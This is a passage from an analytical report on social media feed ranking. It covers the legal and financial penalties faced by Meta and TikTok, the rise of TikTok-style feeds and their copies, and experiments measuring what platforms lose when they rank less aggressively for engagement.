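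Facebook eventually went further. By October 2021 it had reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. In August that year it announced that it was expanding tests of a feed that put less emphasis on whether someone was likely to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, said that the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The announcement followed an advertiser boycott over hate speech and the storming of the Capitol on 6 January, and users were saying in Facebook's surveys that they wanted less politics. As YouTube had done with borderline videos, Facebook relied less on engagement for particular subjects but kept it as the general basis for ranking.

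### Cambridge Analytica and the $5 billion fine

The largest penalties of these years came from a scandal unrelated to ranking. A personality quiz on Facebook had collected data from about 87 million profiles, most of them belonging to people who had never taken the quiz. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which used it to target ads. Lawsuits began on 20 March 2018, two months after Zuckerberg announced the new ranking, and people have confused the two stories ever since.

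Facebook's shares fell about 19% on 26 July 2018, wiping out roughly $120 billion of market value, after the company reported that second-quarter revenue had risen 42% but forecast slower growth. Executives attributed part of the expected slowdown to Stories, a format that earned less from ads, and part to giving users more choice over their privacy. Investors were lowering their expectations of future profit rather than punishing Facebook for either scandal, and the fall took no cash out of the company. Shareholders began suing the next day over how Facebook had disclosed the results. Their case, since combined with the Cambridge Analytica shareholder suits, was still in court in February 2026, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its quarterly accounts.

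The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled its own privacy case against Facebook in 2019 for $5 billion. Facebook paid in April 2020. The fine equaled about three weeks of its revenue that year, which was $86 billion. By 2021, nearly three billion people were using the service. A separate $725 million settlement with American users, agreed in 2022, became final only in May 2025.

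The settlement also put Facebook under an order governing its privacy practices, which could cost the company more than the fine. In 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order by banning commercial use of minors' data and limiting the company's ability to launch new products. Meta has challenged the proposal in court, and the FTC paused its proceeding in July 2025.

The settlement punished how Facebook had handled data, and gave the company no reason to change what its feed rewarded.

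### What Haugen's disclosures cost

Haugen's documents were about ranking, so they are a better test of whether anyone would punish Facebook for it. They led to a hearing in Congress and weeks of bad press. Starting in September 2021, governments sent Meta requests and opened investigations into its algorithms, its enforcement of its own rules and its users' well-being.

Shareholders also sued that October, arguing that the company had misled them. In September 2024 a judge allowed some of their claims about content enforcement and well-being to proceed but dismissed those about algorithms. The shareholders restored the algorithm claims in an amended complaint in February 2026, and Meta moved to dismiss the complaint the next month. Even if the shareholders win, Meta will be liable only for misleading investors about the ranking, so a company that accurately described an equally aggressive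 formula would have little to fear from such a case.

The disclosures therefore hurt Facebook's reputation much more than its finances, at least directly. Lawsuits over harm to young people, which began in January 2022, came closer to making the company pay for the design of its feed. None of the penalties from the Federal Trade Commission or the Cambridge Analytica litigation was for the MSI formula.

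### The $25 billion judgment in New Mexico

The largest penalty came on 21 October 2026, more than eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, when Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading people about Facebook. The state had sued in 2021, and on 25 September 2026 a jury had found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading.

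The statements date from 2010 to 2021 and cover data practices, misinformation, hate speech and whether Facebook enforced its rules equally, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026). Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then his chief operating officer, made many of them. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports Mathew's finding that Facebook continued making these promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, it promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands.

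The penalty is so large because of how the jury counted violations, each of which can carry a penalty of up to $5,000 under state law. The jury multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have encountered them and arrived at 43,899,720 violations, about 21 for every resident. At the maximum rate, the penalty would be about $219.5 billion. Mathew cut it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 a violation.

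Meta said the same day that it would appeal, and its chief legal officer was confident of winning. The company had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, while the state wanted $35 billion to $40 billion. Lawyers interviewed in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) thought the counting was the weakest part of the judgment. New Mexico had about 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020, out of 2.1 million residents. Counting only users would lower the maximum by a third, to roughly $146 billion, which is still far more than Mathew awarded. Requiring proof that someone actually saw each statement would hurt the state much more, because Meta's lawyers say the jury did not find that any New Mexican had seen one. Meta could also challenge the penalty in the US Supreme Court as an excessive fine.

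Delay will cost Meta money this time, because interest runs at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day, until it pays. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years. If Meta lost the appeal after four years, simple interest would bring the bill to $40 billion. Mathew has yet to decide whether to order changes at the company, such as the independent monitor that the state wants.

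Meta can afford the $25 billion judgment, which equals about five weeks of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $64.6 billion. The 2019 fine equaled three weeks of revenue. The judgment is also about two and a half times the quarter's profit of $9.86 billion, although a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement over teenagers' mental health had already reduced that profit, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used Meta's apps each day in September, 100 million more than a year before.

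The penalty comes to nearly $18,000 for each active user in New Mexico, far more than Meta could hope to earn from them in advertising. If every state had won on the same scale, the total would have threatened the company, but most of the others had settled. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that 48 states gave up their Cambridge Analytica claims in an $18 billion settlement that August. Hendricks gives a far lower figure, $459 million for 46 states and two territories, which may cover only some of the claims they settled.

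Meta's shares were up 2% after the judge announced the penalty, and rose as much as 7% after the company published its results that evening, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The results make it impossible to isolate how investors reacted to the judgment, but they evidently didn't expect it to ruin the company.

The judgment is more closely connected to ranking than the 2019 fine, because it also covers what Facebook told people about misinformation and hate speech. If the formula helped such posts spread, as the company's own tests suggested, it made those promises harder to keep. But the liability came from Facebook's false statements, and the same statements would have left it just as exposed with a chronological feed. Facebook could have avoided this liability without changing its ranking by saying less about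 how well it controlled the results. The case is therefore mostly a lesson in what executives should say in public, rather than in how hard a company should optimize.

Competitors put pressure on the MSI ranking. It favoured conversations among friends over passive viewing, while TikTok was building a feed almost entirely from strangers' videos. Facebook later lost users' time to TikTok.

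## TikTok's For You feed and the rivals that copied it

The Chinese company ByteDance launched TikTok in the United States in 2018. The app opens on the For You page, an endless series of short videos, nearly all from accounts the user does not follow. Users spend more than 70% of their time on TikTok in this feed, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in an antitrust case against Meta. The app had 93 million monthly American users in September 2020 and more than 170 million at the start of 2025.

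Facebook and Instagram originally showed people posts from their friends. In *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep*, the technology writer Eugene Wei describes such a feed as using a map of who knows whom to approximate each person's interests. The approximation is often poor, since two people can be friends without sharing a hobby. A friend-based feed also has fewer posts to choose from. If someone has 300 friends who each post twice a week, the feed can draw on about 86 new posts a day, while TikTok can pick from every public video on the app.

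### One video at a time

A feed of friends' posts usually shows several at once. Wei (2020), in *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, points out that the app then can't tell which post the reader is looking at, or what the reader thinks of it unless they press a button. TikTok fills the screen with one video that starts playing immediately, so everything the viewer does next is a reaction to that video. Letting it loop suggests interest, and swiping it away after two seconds suggests boredom. A viewer who watches for half an hour, averaging 15 seconds per video, gives TikTok 120 such reactions without pressing a button.

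The early swipe is especially useful because it signals dislike without the user having to press a button. Facebook mostly collected positive reactions. Wei explains that its system might detect that someone was opening the app less often, but by then it was hard to work out which posts had bored them. Wei exaggerates the contrast a little, since a scrolling feed can also record how long a post stays on the screen, but that measure is noisier when other posts are visible too.

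According to Wei, TikTok's staff and image-recognition software also label videos, so the system has some information about them before any viewer has watched them.

### The leaked formula

In December 2021 the New York Times obtained an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which TikTok confirmed was genuine. Gizmodo reprinted its simplified scoring formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

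The published version doesn't define the symbols. The natural reading is that P is the predicted chance of an action, E is the expected viewing time and V is the value TikTok puts on each. If so, the formula is the same kind of weighted sum that X and Facebook use.

Suppose a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, each second of viewing 0.1 and a play 0.5, and that two videos each have a 90% chance of being played. A cooking video has a 5% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 20 seconds, so it scores 3.15. A joke has a 10% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 6 seconds, so it scores 2.65. The cooking video ranks first even though the joke is twice as likely to be liked. Under Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions", which gave 30 points for a significant comment and none for viewing alone, the joke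 would probably have ranked first.

The real formula is much more complicated, according to the document, which is clearer about the purpose. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists four goals: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform. Gizmodo reported that the "ultimate goal" was to increase daily users, and that the feed optimized for whether people came back and how long they stayed.

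Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document, called the method "traditional stuff". He attributed TikTok's advantage to its enormous volume of data, its highly engaged users and their willingness to let software choose for them, in comments quoted by FlowingData (2021). If he is right, a competitor needed the full-screen format, a supply of short videos and a large audience, rather than a secret formula. Meta and YouTube already had the audience.

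### Updates every minute

A recommender system also has to keep up with users' changing tastes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a ByteDance system of the same name that does this within minutes. Recommender models commonly learn in batches, where engineers collect past behaviour, retrain the model and then replace the old version. Monolith keeps training after launch. It matches each new click or like with the data the system had when it showed the item, and trains on the pair straight away.

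ByteDance's models take up several terabytes, too much to copy to the servers every minute. Most of that space is a table with an entry for each user and each item. Only a small part of the table changes in any one minute, so ByteDance sends out just the changed entries. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 changed entries of 4 kilobytes each come to about 400 megabytes. The rest of the model changes more slowly, so a daily update is enough.

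Liu and colleagues tested how much frequent updates improved the model, using seven days of public advertising data. They measured the chance that the model would rank a random ad that someone clicked above a random ad that someone ignored. It was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with updates every half hour. Most of the gain came with the five-hour updates. A live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models improved this measure much more, by between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't explain why the improvement was so much larger in the live test.

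Neither test involved a video feed. Liu and colleagues cite short-video ranking as a reason for building such systems, but they identify the product that uses Monolith as BytePlus Recommend, a ByteDance recommendation service. The paper is good evidence of ByteDance's engineering but only indirect evidence of how the For You feed works.

### The time Meta lost

Meta's internal estimates, disclosed at its antitrust trial, show how quickly TikTok hurt the company. In 2019, when few Americans had the app, Meta already blamed TikTok for almost a quarter of Instagram's year-on-year loss of user time. Use of Meta's apps in the first half of 2020 was 5% below expectations, partly because of TikTok, and the board heard that TikTok's growth would probably cost Meta $3 billion in advertising revenue.

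By 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4–7%, and by 17–26% among those who had downloaded TikTok. The two ranges are consistent if about a quarter of Facebook's users had the app, in which case Meta could expect the loss to grow as more of them downloaded it. But people who downloaded TikTok may already have been tiring of Facebook, so the estimates could overstate TikTok's effect.

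Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" ranking the same year TikTok arrived in America, but we can't tell from these figures whether a different ranking would have kept more people on Facebook.

### Reels, Shorts and Spotlight

Every large competitor copied the format within about three years. Instagram added Reels in August 2020 and Snapchat launched Spotlight that November. YouTube brought Shorts to the United States in March 2021, and Facebook added its own Reels later that year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted TikTok's statement to Australian regulators that its videos, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable".

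Between January 2023 and January 2025, the share of time that went to Reels, which consists entirely of unconnected content, more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. Over the same two years, the share of time Americans spent looking at friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook, to 17% (which implies about 22% in January 2023), and by more than a third on Instagram, to 7%.

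Meta measured the effect of Reels by withholding it from a randomly chosen group of Instagram users. Compared with that group, people who had Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had ever changed time spent by close to 48%. A similar test on Facebook had similar results. For comparison, YouTube's engineers had been pleased with changes that raised watch time by 0.2%.

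The test is strong evidence that Reels increased use, but Reels combined a new format, a new supply of videos and a new way of ranking them, so the 48% can't all be credited to the ranking. Some of the extra time must also have come from TikTok, where people without Reels on Instagram could still watch short videos.

Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and expected to spend $4.5 billion in 2025. It also showed fewer ads there than in the main feed, and TikTok estimated internally that the shift to Reels would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta had done the same when people moved to phones, and later to Stories: it showed them few ads until the habit was established and then added more. Ads as a share of posts in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022. By the time of the trial in 2025, Meta had started to raise the share on Reels too.

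TikTok had much less success copying its rivals' social features than they had copying its feed. It added messaging, a way to import contacts and a tab for friends' videos. Fewer than 10% of users import their contacts, and the Friends tab accounts for about 1% of time spent on the app.

### Did users want fewer friends and more strangers?

Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends. The FTC, which brought the antitrust case, argued that Meta could ignore these users because it had a monopoly. Judge James Boasberg rejected the argument, partly because of an experiment in which Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some feeds by 20% and cut it by 20% in others. Time spent hardly changed in either group. He concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

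The experiment shows that friends' posts were not what kept people on Facebook. It is weaker evidence about what people wanted, because it relies on time spent as the measure. Years earlier, YouTube's engineers had stopped equating the two after finding that people regret some of what they watch. Total time could also stay the same even if users liked a feed better.

Ranking was only one reason friends' posts disappeared. The District Court lists six changes that together remade Facebook and Instagram: TikTok arrived, phones became common, mobile data became fast enough for video, AI got much better at picking videos, friend lists went stale as people stayed connected to acquaintances from long ago, and sharing moved from public posts to private messages. According to an Instagram presentation, the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be responsible, and the app was running out of friends' posts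 to show.

That explanation is convincing for the later years, but the shortage may be partly a result of ranking. Facebook's researchers suspected in 2017 that professional content was crowding out posts by ordinary people. People have less reason to post a holiday photo when it has to compete with the best videos in the world.

### The share-price fall of February 2022

On 3 February 2022 Meta's shares fell 26.4%. According to the Los Angeles Times (2022), this erased more than $230 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then. The day before, Meta had forecast much lower revenue than analysts expected and reported that Facebook had lost daily users for the first time. Daily users fell from 1.93 billion to 1.929 billion, or about one in two thousand, according to CBS News.

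Zuckerberg named two main problems in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results Conference Call* (2022). The first was competition, as people had many choices and TikTok was growing very quickly. The second was that Meta's own users were moving to Reels, which earned less than the main feed. The number of ads Meta showed in North America had already fallen by 6% in a year. Other executives added that Apple's new iPhone privacy settings had made ads harder to target and their results harder to measure, and that inflation and supply problems were affecting advertisers.

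The Apple changes may have reduced Meta's 2022 revenue more than Reels did. Michigan Public's *Facebook just had its worst day ever on Wall Street* (2022) reported that Meta expected them to cost it $10 billion that year. TikTok's estimate of a 6% loss from the shift to Reels is about $7 billion, based on advertising revenue of roughly $115 billion in 2021. Investors were also worried about Zuckerberg's plans for virtual reality, a division that had lost $10 billion the year before, and nobody can say how much of the $230 billion was due to TikTok.

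Meta also had a legal reason to emphasize TikTok. Jennifer Rie, an antitrust analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Fortune (2022) that proving Facebook was a monopoly would be harder if it was losing users to TikTok. But the internal estimates from 2019 and 2020 show the company was worried about TikTok well before that call.

The 2022 fall in Meta's market value was almost twice as large as the one in July 2018 and more than nine times the $25 billion judgment in New Mexico, although a fall in market value is not a payment. At least part of it came from investors' fear that Meta was losing the competition for people's time. No scandal over the feed's effects on users had ever reduced the company's value as much in a day. Meta responded by putting more effort into Reels. Its advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024, about 40% more than in 2021.

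### Where people go when an app disappears

The antitrust trial produced unusually good evidence of how easily people move between feeds. The economist John List, an expert witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and recorded how they used their phones. For four weeks he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and gave a control group a fixed payment. The first group cut their use by about two thirds.

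List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of phone time. An app that normally takes up 10% of someone's phone time but receives 27% of the freed time has a ratio of 2.7. A ratio above 1 means people were using the app as a substitute.

| Substitute | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
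| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app had a ratio much above 1, apart from phone browsers, which are a way to reach other sites.

Outages produced similar results. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC considered a closer competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58% or 72% more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, depending on the data used, and 10% or 12% more on Facebook. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram. Even a 90-minute YouTube outage in 2018 raised time on Facebook by 7%.

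An outage is too short to show whether people change their habits. India's ban is better evidence because TikTok disappeared there in mid-2020 and didn't come back. List built a "synthetic India", a weighted average of other countries whose use of Facebook and Instagram had matched India's before the ban. After nine months, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook, while the synthetic India showed no change. Time on Instagram rose by 150% in India and by about 25% in the synthetic India, so if nothing else had changed, the ban roughly doubled the time Indians spent on Instagram.

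Instagram introduced Reels in India within two weeks of the ban, before most countries had it, so some of the increase on Instagram may reflect the arrival of Reels as well as the loss of TikTok. The Facebook figure is less affected, since Facebook's version of Reels came later. Indian users also had fewer established short-video alternatives than Americans would have today.

List worked for Meta, which wanted to show that its users had other choices. Still, the separate pieces of evidence agree, some of the figures came from YouTube's records, and the FTC offered no measurements of its own on where users went. The evidence suggests that a company that makes its feed less absorbing could lose users to rivals, but it doesn't show how many would leave over a modest change. The tests made an app costly to use or removed it altogether, and none of them varied how aggressively a feed was ranked.

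### What the court decided

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking". The FTC defined this market as only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that he decided only whether Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not whether it had one when it bought the two companies.

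The judge in the FTC's antitrust case against Meta found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had developed nearly identical main features and competed for the same time. Meta had about 30% of time spent in a market that included both TikTok and YouTube. With TikTok but not YouTube included, the FTC's expert put Meta's share at 54% in 2025, down from the 58% that Meta's expert estimated for 2022. Differences between the two experts' methods could account for some of the fall.

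Copying TikTok therefore helped Meta by bringing users back and by making its apps so similar to TikTok that the FTC could no longer separate them. In August 2026, Meta told the appeal court that friends' posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still trying to revive the case that October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

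The court had to define a market, so it asked which apps people treat as substitutes. It did not rule on the effects of engagement ranking, such as whether it harmed anyone or whether Meta would have done better with a different formula.

The trial produced evidence about how backlash affects Meta's business. Meta regularly asks users whether the company cares about them and whether its apps are good for the world. The Cambridge Analytica scandal caused the largest drop ever in these ratings, but a Meta study found that such opinions had no consistent effect on how often people posted, commented or liked things, or on advertising revenue. The FTC took this as a sign that unhappy users had nowhere to go, while the District Court thought the surveys mostly reflected news coverage.

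TikTok's lead in attention has not yet stopped YouTube's and Meta's revenues from growing. Usage data from February 2025 suggested that people in the United States and Canada spent more time on TikTok than on either Facebook or Instagram, though the court warned that this data had several inaccuracies. TikTok's revenue can't be compared directly with Instagram's, because Meta reports revenue for its apps together and ByteDance has long kept TikTok's private.

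### The American law that forced a sale

TikTok's heaviest penalty in the United States was that its owner, ByteDance, lost control of the American business. In April 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless ByteDance sold that business by 19 January 2025. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or secretly influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, relying on the concern about data. TikTok then shut down its American service for about half a day, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while the companies negotiated.

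A joint venture took control of TikTok's American operations in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

The law barred any new owner from working with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, and the joint venture is supposed to retrain it on American users' data. But this restriction concerns who controls the ranking. Congress set no limit on how strongly TikTok may optimize the feed for viewing time, and the law could equally have applied to a Chinese-owned app with a chronological feed and enough users. The European Commission's case over TikTok's addictive design comes much closer to penalizing the optimization.

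TikTok's success made it a target, because a foreign app with 170 million American users worries legislators more than one with a million. Even so, Instagram and YouTube could offer nearly the same feed without facing a forced sale. India had also cited national security when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash. Many of the hours Indians had spent on TikTok went to Meta's apps, which also ranked their feeds for engagement.

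## What happens when a platform turns engagement down

People who lost access to TikTok, or were paid to use Instagram less, mostly moved to similar apps. If a company ranks less aggressively for engagement, the change is milder because the app remains available but its feed becomes less absorbing. Several experiments since 2020 have tested this milder change directly.

### Three months of chronological feeds

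The largest experiment took place during the 2020 US presidential election. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their co-authors studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen part of each group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ordinary ranked feed. The results appeared in *Science* in 2023.

Meta helped run the experiment. It could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced their independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

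The volunteers were heavy users. Those with the ordinary Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the site each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Dividing 1.37 by 1.73 gives a loss of about 21%. Cunningham and colleagues put the losses at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. (Iyer's primer gives a fall of 73%, which is a misreading.)

Some of the lost time went to other apps. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the project, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that people with the chronological Facebook feed used Instagram more, while people with the chronological Instagram feed used TikTok more. Iyer puts the increases over the whole study at 2.19 hours on TikTok (36%) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (20%), or about one and a half minutes a day on TikTok and nearly four on YouTube. Meta could therefore have kept part of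 the time lost by turning down Facebook's ranking, but turning down Instagram's would have helped Instagram's main rivals.

A 10–20% drop in time spent would have cost Meta between $8.6 billion and $17 billion in 2020 if revenue had fallen in proportion. By comparison, the Federal Trade Commission's one-time privacy fine was $5 billion. The estimate is crude, because the volunteers were not typical users and a shortage of ad space would have raised ad prices. Still, it suggests that a company would give up ranking voluntarily only if it feared a very large penalty.

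A companion experiment made a smaller change by removing all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Time spent on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above the national average to 64% above it, with no significant rise in the use of other apps. Posts from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Participants also knew less about the news afterwards, because the reshares had included a lot of reliable reporting. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist had proposed limiting only the deepest reshares, which would presumably have reduced time spent by less than 5%.

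### What the chronological feed contained

In Facebook's chronological feed, uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed, but posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6%, and political posts rose by 15.2%. In Instagram's chronological feed, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1% and uncivil posts did not decrease.

Untrustworthy posts probably rose because the chronological feed dropped most of the quality filters along with the engagement predictions. This would explain the rise even if engagement ranking favours bad content. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar result from Twitter's long-running chronological group, whose members saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts.

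After three months, the researchers found that the chronological feed had made no significant difference to how strongly people disliked the other party, how far apart they were on issues or how much they knew about politics. Meta could reasonably cite this in its defence. But a company hoping to win credit for healthier politics would have had little to show for the 20% drop in time spent, because polarization did not measurably improve.

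### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most participants in the Meta experiment had used ranked feeds for years, and switching off a ranked feed may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. They recruited X users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023 and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who finished included previous users of both feeds; 24% of the original participants had chosen the chronological one.

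Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who started on the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

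The second result can't be compared directly with the 20% loss at Facebook, though it seems to suggest that platforms lose less by showing restraint. Facebook recorded the time people spent, while Gauthier and colleagues asked people about their use. They also paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and about 15% admitted they mostly hadn't.

People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize matters such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off did not make people less conservative. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. A company that abandons ranking therefore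 doesn't return its users to the feed they would have had without it.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used past behaviour to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. The results were mixed, with engagement increasing in about a third of the months studied. This is weaker evidence than the randomized tests because the simulation counts someone as a follower of an account only if they retweeted it the month before, which leaves out everyone who reads without reposting.

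### Removing the hostile posts

A company could also keep its ranked feed and remove the worst of what it promotes. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this without any company's permission. They persuaded 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen subset of these users for the next six weeks.

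The extension measured toxicity with a machine-learning model that predicted how many people out of ten would find a text rude enough to make someone leave a discussion. It hid anything that scored above three, which removed only 7% of posts and comments but cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People also spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer ads there. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer ads. The Facebook drop was 2.3 ads a day, which would be worth about $5.60 per person a year at the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads. That estimate covers only browsing on a computer, and most people use Facebook on a phone.

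Meanwhile, people spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Other users and other sites would get part of that benefit, but the platform that hid toxic posts would bear all the lost advertising revenue, unless advertisers paid more to appear on a cleaner site.

People who used a platform less did not necessarily miss the toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing for doing so. Yet there was only suggestive evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts in future than neutral ones. Profane posts that weren't hateful had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than the milder versions. Someone can click on an argument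 out of curiosity and still wish they had never seen it. YouTube's satisfaction surveys came from the same observation that people regret some of what they watch.

Two other experiments suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) moved politically hostile posts down some people's X feeds and up others'. Moving them down made people less angry and sad while using the feed, and moving them up made people angrier and sadder by about the same amount. Neither change significantly affected time spent or the number of posts and replies. The result may differ from the browser extension's partly because the extension removed posts, while reordering keeps them available to anyone who scrolls far enough. The test may also have been too small to detect a loss of a few per cent, which would matter a lot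 to a company.

The other test took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 Americans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the reach of toxic posts and of people who posted constantly. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed.

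A platform earns nothing from users' enjoyment of a feed unless it makes them return more often. Bluesky users also lean left, and those who joined partly to escape X may dislike outrage more than most people do. Even so, the engagement feed did not significantly increase posting, liking or sharing over the eight weeks, so a platform running it would have had more hostility with little visible gain in engagement.

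### Losses that fade

Companies sometimes gain by holding back. When Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, their visits fell at first but their use eventually rose, according to the analysts' own account, reproduced in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The analysts kept the test running for a year because they suspected that more satisfied users would come to use the app more. Facebook kept only the notifications that people were likely to rate five out of five in a survey.

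A system that picks notifications by how likely people are to tap them will send many to people who were about to open the app anyway. Instagram's engineers therefore also built a model that estimates whether a notification causes a visit. Meta (2022) reports that the model let them send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (Meta, 2025) describes a later change that demoted repetitive notifications, which again reduced the daily number and raised the share that people tapped. Dropping the least interesting notifications would raise that share even if nobody behaved differently.

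Google had faced the same problem with advertising. Its search engineers studied "ads blindness", in which poor ads teach people to ignore all ads. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measured it. The basic method is to show one group more ads for several weeks, then show everyone the same ads and compare how often the groups click. Any remaining difference must come from what people learned earlier.

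In a hypothetical example, a search engine shows two ads on each of 1,000 result pages. People click on 4% of the ads, and each click brings in 50 cents, for $40 in revenue. Adding a third, less relevant ad to each page lowers the click rate to 3.5% but raises revenue to $52.50. A two-week test would end there, and the change would look like a success. If people then learn to ignore the ads and the click rate falls to 2.5%, revenue drops to $37.50, less than at the start.

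Google cut advertising on mobile searches by 50% because of this research, according to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a personal blog post that praises the research. Google could wait for people to start trusting its ads again because few of them were likely to switch search engines. A video app has less time if its users also have TikTok on their phones, since they can easily switch.

Removing low-quality content from a feed can also lower engagement at first and raise it later. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. When Facebook ran a two-year test without some of its quality terms, activity ended up lower. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that many quality measures increase the number of users who stay. Several platforms said that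 at least one of their models for predicting users' answers to survey questions about a post also has this effect, but no clear public evidence supports that claim.

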